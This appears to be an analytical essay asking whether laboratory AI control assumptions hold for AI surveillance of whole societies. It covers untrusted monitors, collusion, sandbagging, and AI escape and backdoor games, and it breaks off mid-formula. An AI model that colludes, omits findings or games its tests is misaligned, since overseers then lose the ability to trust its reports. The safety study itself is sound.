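# Where the assumptions of laboratory AI control fail in society-wide AI surveillance

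## The laboratory setup and the proposal for society-wide surveillance

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a developer can get useful work from a model that may be misaligned, meaning that it may knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent. Much other safety research aims to prevent misalignment through training. Control researchers assume that this training may have failed, and they design control protocols, which are sets of rules for using the model so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries.

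Society-wide surveillance here means continuous AI monitoring of whole economies and populations, possibly including other countries, to find and stop catastrophic activity, such as a secret project to build a dangerous AI system or the preparation of a biological weapon. Some writers on catastrophic risk have proposed versions of it.

In both the laboratory setup and the proposed surveillance, AI systems read more material than humans could, to find acts that someone may be hiding. A government that set up such surveillance would need reasons to rely on its AI systems, and control protocols are an obvious source. Those protocols rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook in a laboratory, because so much of the setting belongs to the developer.

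### A model its developer does not trust

Greenblatt and colleagues proposed control protocols in 2023 meant to withstand deliberate subversion by a language model. Researchers now apply control techniques to AI agents while the agents run, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

Suppose a developer wants a capable model to write software. The model proposes an action, such as a change to the code, and an AI monitor gives it a suspicion score. An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the actions of people, firms or other AI systems and flags suspicious ones. Actions with low scores go ahead. Those with the highest scores go to human auditors, who closely examine as many as they have time for and reject whatever looks like sabotage. Before relying on this setup, the developer asks a red team, people or models who play the adversary, to attack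 it. The red team's success rate serves as an estimate of the remaining risk.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They treat the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be disloyal. The model has limited access, its actions are logged, and it runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. A cheap monitoring system reads everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and more expensive monitors. They argue that human overseers alone would not be enough for sufficiently powerful systems, because supervision gets harder as the system's abilities increasingly exceed the overseer's, especially at machine speed and scale.

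Control protocols differ in what they use as the monitor. Trusted monitoring uses a trusted model, one that its overseers have good reason to think will not work against them, usually because it is too weak to do so. Untrusted monitoring uses an untrusted model, one capable enough that its overseers cannot rule out that it is working against them. A trusted model and human audits then check the untrusted monitor.

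Untrusted monitoring uses a strong model as the monitor because a weak one may miss what a strong model hides, but a strong monitor might let a harmful action pass on purpose. Shah and colleagues therefore require that any safety argument based on supervision hold up against collusion, where the monitor is also misaligned and does not report what it sees. Nobody has a settled answer to collusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists the unverified alignment of overseer AIs as a core gap and says that developers' growing use of AI to oversee AI inside their own companies makes it worse.

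### The four premises

The safety claim is that if the model produced something harmful, the developer would notice and act in time to prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues call an argument of this form a supervision safety case (a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe).

The claim depends on the probability q that the overseers catch a given harmful attempt before it does damage. Suppose that q is the same for every attempt, that attempts are independent, and that the developer shuts the model down at the first catch. A model that keeps trying until it is caught then gets at least one attack through with probability 1 − q, and the expected number of successful attacks is (1 − q)/q. That number is about 0.11 when q is 0.9, one when q is 0.5, and nine when q is 0.1. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the probability of at least one success matters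 most, and q has to be very close to 1.

Four premises stand behind a claim that q is high, that a catch really ends the matter, and that anyone knows what q is.

1. The trusted weaker model. The overseers have a model that they have good reason to trust and that is still strong enough to check the untrusted model's work usefully. This premise contributes independence. Some judgment of the work comes from a source other than the possible adversary. Without it, the overseers' estimate of q could rest on reports from the very system under suspicion.

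2. The fixed human audit budget. The audit budget is the number of cases that humans can examine closely in a given period. The premise is that this number is known and is large enough, relative to the cases that deserve a look, for a real attack to have a good chance of reaching a person who recognises it. It contributes a final judgment that no AI system makes. It also gives the overseers something to compare the monitor's scores with. The auditing has to be real for this to work. Reviewers who lack good evidence, or the hours to study it, or the power to stop an action and change what happens next, are mostly signing forms, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

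3. The controlled environment. The overseer sees every relevant action and can block it, undo it or stop the system. This premise contributes the step from noticing to preventing. It also justifies the part of the calculation where the first catch ends the series of attempts. A developer has an unusual advantage here, since AI systems will probably do narrower jobs than human employees, which lets the developer cut their permissions more finely, as Shah and colleagues observe.

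4. The red-team estimate. An attack policy is the rule by which an adversary chooses when and how to do harm. The premise is that a red team can find attack policies at least about as good as the real adversary's, so that its success rate is a fair or pessimistic guide to the real one. It contributes the number itself. In Shah and colleagues' control evaluations, the red team may retrain or prompt the developer's own model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the harm, and the developer observes how far the model gets.

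The premises support each other. For example, a good trusted model makes a small audit budget go further, and tight control over the environment narrows the range of attacks a red team has to imagine. A failure of one premise can therefore raise the demands on the others.

The argument for AI control is unfinished even in the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that Korbak and colleagues have outlined the structure of a safety case based on control, but that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case for a real deployment. The proposal for society-wide surveillance is therefore being compared with a method that is still being tested.

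Researchers devised these methods for a developer's own systems. Shah and colleagues set aside harms that arise from many people, organisations and AI systems acting on each other, because those often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts control of a given system in one chapter and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem in another, where it acknowledges that adversaries can get round most of the methods listed there. The test is therefore whether the assurance that the premises give a developer transfers to a government. If a premise fails for a country, that does not mean the researchers made a mistake.

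### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing and global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. None drawn so far has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

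The default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would not help much, since some people would not care about getting caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

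Bostrom then argues by elimination. He argues that a general halt to technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though holding back particular dangerous lines of research can make sense. Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many destructive people a given black ball would require, so Bostrom suggests spreading one's uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people covers only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 5 to 10 per cent of a range three to six orders wide. This fits his estimate that halving it might remove 5 or 10 per cent of the risk.

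That leaves two remedies, preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups from carrying out gravely illegal acts, with extremely high reliability. Global governance would stop states from using a destructive technology on each other and deal with states that refuse to police their own people. Bostrom writes that if one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the necessary controls.

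Bostrom sketches the policing side in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies the wearer's activity in real time and sends suspicious feeds to a monitoring station, where a human officer reviews them. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

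This closely resembles the laboratory arrangement, with AI scoring, human review of a flagged minority, and the power to intervene. In the vignette, both AI mechanisms and human overseers watch the officers for abuse of their power. But Bostrom describes no comparable check on the software that selects what the officers see, which is an important difference from the laboratory.

Bostrom warns that stronger social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He also warns that people who believe everything they do is recorded might become guarded and conventional, and that a world government could become a single point of failure. Better domestic surveillance might even worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that governed their own populations effectively. Bostrom calls the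 vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but holds that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He does not say whether surveillance would be desirable all things considered, and he suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

### Objections

Some criticism concerns the vulnerable world hypothesis itself. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if civilisation stays in its semi-anarchic state. He takes the vulnerable world seriously, but notes that the claim is not empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and how they interact. People's views on it tend to follow the intuitions of their own fields. Such intuitions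 are equally weak grounds for permanently changing how states treat their citizens and for dismissing the danger.

The elimination step can also be challenged. Few people want to end civilisation, and fewer still also have the skill and means to do it. Groups that threaten mass violence for a political purpose may be willing to bargain. Governments can restrict materials, control who buys them, or screen the staff of a few dangerous laboratories, all at far lower cost than watching everybody. Bostrom accepts much of this for particular threats, but answers that these alternatives fail when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his example. The strength of that answer depends on how likely such a technology is, and nobody has good evidence about that.

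Mass surveillance has drawbacks even if well-meaning people run the system. Constant observation can inhibit unpopular thought even before anyone abuses the records. Once the apparatus exists, it is easy to extend it to lesser crimes or to peaceful protest. It would also attract the people one would least want working there. Bostrom replies that a state cannot build a reliable system in the days after a dangerous discovery, so it may have to build one beforehand and keep it mostly idle. He admits that this means accepting a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A carefully designed project in calm times might still be less dangerous than a rushed one after a disaster, and requiring the consent of several independent parties before the system operates could lower the risk further.

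The objection most relevant to AI control is about effectiveness. Surveillance that misses catastrophes has most of the drawbacks and little of the benefit, and it may leave a society worse prepared because people relax other defences. It can also lead to innocent people being punished. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The case for surveillance therefore needs an argument that the monitoring works to a very high standard.

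Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that other solutions exist, but he also asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks while preserving liberties at least as good as today's. He does not mean a mathematical proof about the real world. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely delegate work to parties with different motives, because this leaves obvious improvements untried. A control protocol might be one way to provide part of such a guarantee.

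### Karnofsky's narrower proposal

Bostrom writes about dangerous technology in general. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, considers a narrower case, in which cautious AI developers and governments have to contain less cautious ones. Two of the measures he proposes are relevant here.

He uses "global monitoring" to mean an arrangement in which cautious actors would ideally learn of every project to build a dangerous AI system and be able to stop it, though a partial version could still give them more time. He imagines the arrangement growing in stages. Researchers develop tests for dangerous systems, leading companies commit themselves to the tests, other companies feel pressure to follow, and governments eventually write the same principles into enforceable regulations and treaties. Monitoring could extend to states that have not agreed to it, as American monitoring of foreign nuclear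 programmes does today. Governments could respond with anything from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks or military force, and in an emergency they might have to choose on limited information.

"Defensive deployment" means holding an AI system back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then urgently using it to reduce the danger from others. He lists several uses, including having AI systems look for signs of dangerous AI projects worldwide and even interfere with them. He also suggests that rival projects might let each other's AI systems inspect them, with the systems designed to report only what is relevant to risk.

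Defensive deployment requires a system that is already safe enough to use. Developers who have established that their system meets this condition have much less need of a control protocol. If they have not established it but their government judges that it cannot wait, the government will be running monitors it does not fully trust, and it will need something like the laboratory's four premises to make up for that lack of trust. A government is most likely to be in this position when dangerous projects are close to completion, which is also when the argument for global monitoring is most pressing.

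### Detection and honesty

A surveillance system of this kind raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the monitor detects violations by the watched parties, and whether the monitor itself stays honest, meaning that it reports what it finds. A watched party is any person, firm, state or AI system whose actions a monitor reads.

Detection depends on conditions outside the agency. Bostrom's examples include how long an attack takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether a monitor can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The difficulty can be described with the base rate, which is the share of all observed actions that are violations, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flags. (Bostrom's hundred innocents per plotter is a different ratio, which depends on both.) Even a perfectly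 honest monitor can do badly at detection because violations are rare and well hidden.

A dishonest monitor may be excellent at recognising violations and still leave some out of its reports. Good results on detection tests do not show that a monitor is honest, since it could do well on planted examples and behave differently on real ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested.

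In the laboratory, the two questions are closely related because the developer controls both the watched model and the monitor, which may be another copy of the same model. In society-wide surveillance, the monitors are machines on the agency's premises, but the watched parties are mostly people and institutions with their own purposes, some of them aided by powerful AI systems. An assumption may therefore hold for one question and fail for the other. For example, an agency might have complete control over the computers that run its monitors but none over a foreign laboratory that it wants them to watch.

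In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized country creates an agency by law to find unlicensed projects to build dangerous AI systems and preparations for attacks that could kill very large numbers of people. The agency's AI analysts are AI monitors that also interpret the data and decide what the human officers see. For activity at home, they examine company accounts, payments, electricity use, sales of advanced chips and orders for biological materials. For activity abroad, they use satellite images, shipping records, scientific publications and whatever the intelligence services can supply.

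The analysts run on the most capable model the agency could obtain, because weaker ones missed too much in trials. Neither the agency nor the developer that supplied the model can rule out that it is misaligned, so the analysts are by definition untrusted models. The agency keeps an older, weaker model as its trusted one, employs a fixed staff of human reviewers, and pays a red team to attack the arrangement. It can send inspectors, freeze accounts and shut down a data centre inside the country, and it can pass a warning about activity abroad to the foreign ministry.

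On paper, the agency has a counterpart for almost everything in the developer's laboratory. Suppose a company is secretly training a dangerous model and the agency's daily summary omits it. The company may have disguised its purchases so well that an honest analyst took them for ordinary business, or the analyst may have recognised them and left them out. The officers can't tell which happened from the summary. In the first case the agency needs better data or a more capable analyst, but in the second a more capable analyst could make things worse.

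## The assumption of a trusted weaker model

The agency in the example checks its AI analysts with an older, weaker model that it calls trusted. Calling the model trusted means claiming that specific overseers have specific evidence that it will not work against them on a given task. The agency may have good grounds to trust a model to match invoices against customs records but much poorer grounds to trust it to write the officers' daily summary, because a summary gives it far more room to leave something out. Evidence that satisfies the agency may not satisfy a court or a neighbouring state, since neither saw the training or ran the tests.

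Trust in this sense is separate from competence. A spell-checker, for example, is highly trustworthy but cannot find a secret data centre. The premise requires a model that is both trustworthy and competent, but the usual evidence that a model is trustworthy is also evidence that its competence is limited.

### Weakness as evidence of safety

To subvert a monitoring arrangement, a model would have to recognise that it is part of one, tell real cases from planted ones, work out which omission would help its purpose, and behave consistently over thousands of cases without being detected. If a model fails at these tasks when its overseers openly ask it to try, it is unlikely to be doing them in secret. The main attraction of this argument is that it does not depend on what the model wants, which nobody can reliably find out.

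Trusting a model because it is weak depends on the tests used to measure its capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "sandbagging" as a concern, where a model that can tell it is being tested may understate its harmful capabilities. A low score is therefore good evidence of weakness only if the model is too weak to fake it. Older models are safer to trust because overseers also know roughly how large they are and have watched many people use them for years. Even so, a model too weak to scheme on its own can still have a bias that somebody trained into it, such as a hidden loyalty to its developer.

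The loss in detection is easiest to see when one model grades another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using each judge's own answers as the key. Judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate ones because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

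Some of the honest analyst's best findings at the agency will therefore look like mistakes to the trusted model. The two will disagree often, and most of their disagreements may only reflect the difference in ability. The trusted model can't tell these from the disagreements that point to dishonesty, so somebody else has to sort them.

### Measuring what a weaker overseer can catch

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisor at most of the relevant skills. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this problem by setting language models against each other in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to prevent something and a "Houdini" tries to get past the Guard.

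They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's probability of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, while one rated 400 points lower in the game's own ratings wins about 9 per cent of the time. The study measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. It then fitted a line for each role in each game, relating general ability to skill in that role. The slopes differ a great deal, so the same gap in general ability can be a small disadvantage in one game and a very large one in another.

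| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of higher general ability | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden Mafia player by discussion and voting | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct answer after two debaters argue opposite sides | Helps the judge; debaters stay flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden behaviour that another model added to a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
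| Wargames | A monitor keeps a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months | Helps the monitor; the AI stays flat | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is much better than the others mainly because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. At this gap, the judge does barely better than that.

These are success rates for *nested* scalable oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Engels and colleagues searched for the number of steps that maximizes it. Small steps can help a lot when Guards have the advantage at equal ability, but when Houdinis have it, extra steps mostly add chances to fail, and a single step appears to be best.

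An agency would also need something like this chain over time, because it would have to replace its trusted model as better systems appeared, and it would trust each new model partly on the basis of checks run by the old one. Engels and colleagues describe the general case. If each handover fails with probability p, and a failure is permanent, the probability that all n handovers succeed is (1 − p)^n. With a 10 per cent failure rate, this probability falls below one half at the seventh handover.

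These percentages may not predict how well a government could oversee real systems. The games are simple, and the models date from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive, which is different from a model becoming deceptive through training. The experiments tested only single steps of oversight, and real steps may depend on each other. Arena scores reflect what people like as well as what models can do. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to humans, so real sabotage could be harder to find. On the other hand, a model that plans an escape in a wargame may be much less able to carry it out in reality.

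The Backdoor Code estimate of a 10 per cent oversight success rate needs particular care because it must come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the observed games. In those games, even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly exceed a 50 per cent success rate against the weakest Guards. The comparison between games is more reliable. Overseers do well where the task favours them from the start and where extra ability helps them more than it helps the other side, but they cannot assume that a given task meets these conditions.

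Two papers from 2026 discuss scalable oversight but do not re-estimate the rates. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites the study as complementary to its own method, a safeguard for AI agents that act over many steps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress only in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

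The capability gap may not explain every monitoring failure. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a signal that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. At the signal's strongest setting, the models averaged about 61 per cent, not far above guessing, and the more capable ones did not do detectably better. Once the monitors were told exactly what to compare, they scored close to 100 per cent. This suggests that a monitor can fail because it has not been told what to look for, and that a stronger monitor may fail in the same way, although with only nine models the study could have missed a moderate effect of capability.

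### Two capability gaps in a surveillance agency

A developer that tests an untrusted model against a trusted one has both on its own machines. It can give them the same problems, count how often the trusted model catches the other misbehaving, and delay an upgrade if the capability gap between them grows too large.

The agency has to worry about two gaps in capability. The first is between its trusted model and its own AI analyst, and it affects whether the agency would detect the analyst's dishonesty. The agency can measure this gap much as a developer would, but only if its supplier gives it enough access. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that an organisation running AI models it does not own may have a capable monitor but lack the logs, the version control or the view of the model's tool use that the monitor needs.

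The other distance is between the agency's monitors and whatever AI systems the watched parties use. It affects detection, but the agency cannot measure it because it does not know which models a secret project has, how its staff have modified them, or how much computation they can spend. The agency can compile a table of win rates for every model it can obtain, but the table may not include the models the project uses.

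The two gaps are linked. Upgrading the analyst to keep pace with the watched parties moves it further ahead of the trusted model, but holding it back so that the trusted model can still check it may let the watched parties move ahead of both. Whenever the officers doubt the analyst, they fall back on the trusted model, so the trusted model's strength determines how much they can reliably detect without depending on the analyst's honesty.

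### How quickly the advantage could go

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a trusted model would stay ahead of models the public can run. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models privately and modify them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points, on its index of general capability. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

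Estimates of the lag vary by capability and method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The Singapore Consensus gives a range of 3 to 12 months across capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two, though it warns that technical problems with services that host open models might inflate the measured lag.

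Suppose, generously, that the agency picks the best model in the world as its future trusted model and spends six months vetting it. If downloadable models lag by the four-month average, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model two months before the vetting ended. If they lag by the cyber figure, the agency would be about level with the public or slightly ahead. If the true general lag is nearly eight months, the agency would still be just under two months ahead.

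Epoch gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, so a government that had adopted GPT-5 as its trusted checker would have had roughly eight months before the public could run a comparable model at home.

The agency would choose a model weak enough to trust rather than the best in the world. A model weak enough for its weakness to be good evidence of safety may be less capable than those any competent group can download.

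A government may get early access to closed models, which would keep its analysts several months ahead of groups that rely on downloaded models. That lead could be useful against a small terrorist cell. It is less useful against companies or states with secret frontier projects, which global monitoring is also supposed to find, because they can use their own unreleased systems.

### Trusted by whom?

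A laboratory has one overseer. If the developer's safety staff have good reasons to trust a model, it hardly matters that a competitor does not. A surveillance system that crosses borders has many overseers, and the evidence that convinces one of them to trust a model often will not convince the others.

One government may trust a model because its own engineers trained it, its intelligence service vetted the staff, and its officials have used it for years. A rival government would see each of these as a reason for suspicion, and may also refuse to believe test results that it did not produce. The rival could ask to test the weights itself, but the first government may not want to hand over the monitor it relies on.

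Other states can verify a model's weakness more easily than the other evidence for trusting it, because any state that has the weights can test the model's capabilities itself. But as noted above, a weak model can still have a hidden loyalty, which a rival would fear most. Two states that wanted shared monitoring would therefore have to find or build a monitor that both accept, which is harder than exchanging the ones they already trust.

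A similar problem can arise within one country. An opposition party might accept that the trusted model will not scheme on its own initiative, but suspect that the governing party has tampered with it. The model would still be trusted in the control researcher's sense, but the agency also needs the opposition's confidence if its mandate is to survive an election.

### Many monitors with the same blind spots

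If one trusted model is too weak, the agency could run several and compare their reports. Ten monitors would be far better than one if they erred independently, but several studies suggest that the errors of current models are far from independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlapped, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. They asked nine models to judge 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a more capable Llama model from Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions,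 the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The preference for similar models was weaker, but remained, when the researchers controlled for accuracy.

This is a problem for an agency whose trusted model is an older release from the same developer as its analyst. Even without collusion, the trusted model could rate the analyst's work too favourably because the two make some of the same errors.

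Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. This is a correlation found on multiple-choice questions, and the study's explanation for it is preliminary. But the trend is worrying, because people will rely on AI oversight most when models' mistakes have become hard for humans to find.

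Kim and colleagues found a similar result on a larger scale. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for those shared features.

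This gives some support to the trusted-model premise. A weak model probably shares fewer errors with a strong model than another strong model would, though this is partly because the weak model makes many errors of its own.

A formula shows how much the overlap matters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard result from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, together they carry as much information as

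n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli measured nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority vote of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The table applies the formula to larger numbers.

| Monitors | Effective number if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.2 | If φ = 0.39 |
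|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

However many monitors the agency adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ. A thousand monitors with Kohli's correlation are worth fewer than three.

The effective number describes how well averaging reduces error. An agency trying to prevent catastrophes cares more about the probability that every monitor misses the same violation, and correlated errors can do even more harm here. Suppose that each of ten monitors misses a fifth of violations. If the misses are independent, all ten miss the same violation with probability 0.2^10, about one in ten million. Suppose instead that none of the models recognises a certain 5 per cent of violations, and that misses on the rest are independent. Each monitor still misses a fifth overall, and the correlation between any two is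 only about 0.21, but all ten now miss about one violation in twenty. The agency's probability of catching an attack, q, cannot rise above 0.95 however many more such monitors it buys, and an adversary who happened to find the blind spot would face a q of nearly zero.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

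Two other studies from 2026 found a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. *SynthAVE*, which checked labels for online shopping, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so using different families helps but leaves most of the correlation in place.

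None of these tests resembles surveillance, and some of the overlap comes from questions on which people also disagree. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators, 4.0 to 5.8, were higher than those for the models but also showed dependence. Extra monitors can still help. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than every individual judge in it, although in Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel. But an agency should not multiply its monitors' miss rates together as if their errors were independent.

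Shared errors can also hurt innocent people. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each using a randomly assigned language model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Similarly, if one monitor wrongly flags a harmless company, a second monitor may make the same mistake.

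Correlation can also affect the evidence that a model can be trusted, if AI systems do much of the research that produces this evidence. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, whose paper Clark summarises in *Import AI 459*, expect errors in AI-run alignment research to be harder to spot than those in human research. This is partly because AI-run research shares more common elements than separate human projects do, and partly because AI systems make mistakes that humans find unintuitive. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly argues that institutional checks that look independent can degrade together when the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for interpreting the system improve.

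### What a weak monitor can still do

The most natural reply is that checking is often easier than doing. A weak chess player, for example, can see that a stronger one has delivered checkmate. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes using this for code that human reviewers can no longer follow change by change. People would approve a small number of short, stable decisions and specifications, and machines would check each change against them. Encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that stronger models in Backdoor Code were more likely to produce a working backdoor but, once they had one, were no more likely to get it past the auditor.

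The reply works best where the trusted model has specific information to check against. A government can require some of this information by law. If companies must declare their advanced chips and large training runs, a trusted model can compare the declarations with sales records and electricity use, which is much easier than searching the economy for anything suspicious.

Checking claims against their sources works poorly for omissions. If the analyst reports that a company bought 500 chips, a weaker model can look up the invoices. If the analyst leaves the company out, the report contains no claim to check. The trusted model would have to search the same raw data itself, which is the work the agency bought the stronger analyst to do because the trusted model is too weak for it.

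One can also give the weaker monitor more computation or better information. More computation helps when the task is long rather than difficult, such as reading every invoice instead of one in ten. It helps less with blind spots. Kohli found that the shared errors persisted when the models reasoned step by step and when the prompts changed, so running one model many times would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

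Giving the trusted model better information looks more promising. *The Oversight Gap* suggests that some monitors are already capable enough but lack clear guidance on what to compare. Inside the agency, the trusted model could see the analyst's inputs, drafts and tool use, a level of access that outsiders investigating human officials rarely get. But outside the agency, the parties being watched control much of the available evidence, and a foreign laboratory will not supply its logs.

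The last reply is that a monitor can be strong in one domain and weak in general. Engels and colleagues distinguish skill at a particular oversight task from general ability, and they take the Debate results to mean that a specialised overseer might stay effective against very persuasive systems. A model that is excellent at reading electricity data but poor at everything else would be a useful monitor with little capacity to plot. Specialists that rely on different kinds of data might also share fewer errors than general models, although somebody would have to measure that.

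This is probably the best way for an agency to preserve the assumption, at least for threats that leave clear traces in one kind of data. But a secret AI project may leave only faint traces in several kinds, such as slightly high electricity use, a few odd hires, and a shipment through an unusual port. No specialist would flag its own piece of the evidence. Either the general analyst, which the agency does not trust, or the human reviewers would have to put the pieces together, and the reviewers would first have to be shown the right ones.

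## The assumption of a fixed human audit budget

A developer knows how many cases its human auditors can examine in a day, and it controls how many actions there are to examine. If the auditors fall behind, the developer can slow the model down or give it less work. The agency can hire more reviewers, but it cannot limit the number of payments people make while the reviewers catch up.

### Random audits

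Suppose that auditors pick actions at random and always recognise a violation when they see one. The probability q that they catch a given attempt is then the audited share,

q = audits / actions.

If an adversary makes k independent attempts, the probability that the auditors catch at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

A laboratory that audits a random 100 of a model's 10,000 daily actions has a q of 1 per cent. A model that attempts sabotage once will almost certainly get away with it, but if it tries 300 times, the auditors have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Random audits also spare the overseers from having to guess how the adversary will behave.

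Now suppose the agency watches 1 billion actions a day, 100 of which are real violations, and has enough staff for 500,000 audits a day. It does 5,000 times as many audits as the laboratory, but its q is only 0.05 per cent. Random audits would find one violation every 20 days on average, by which time about 2,000 violations would have happened.

### Adding a monitor

Neither organisation would rely on random audits alone. Suppose both use a monitor that catches 99 per cent of violations and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

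| Per day | Laboratory | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Real violations | 0 or 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | About 10 | About 1 million |
| True alarms | 0 or 1 | 99 |
| Audits available | 100 | 500,000 |
| Alarms that auditors can read | All, with about 90 audits to spare | About half |

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. If b is the base rate, d the share of violations that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate, that share is

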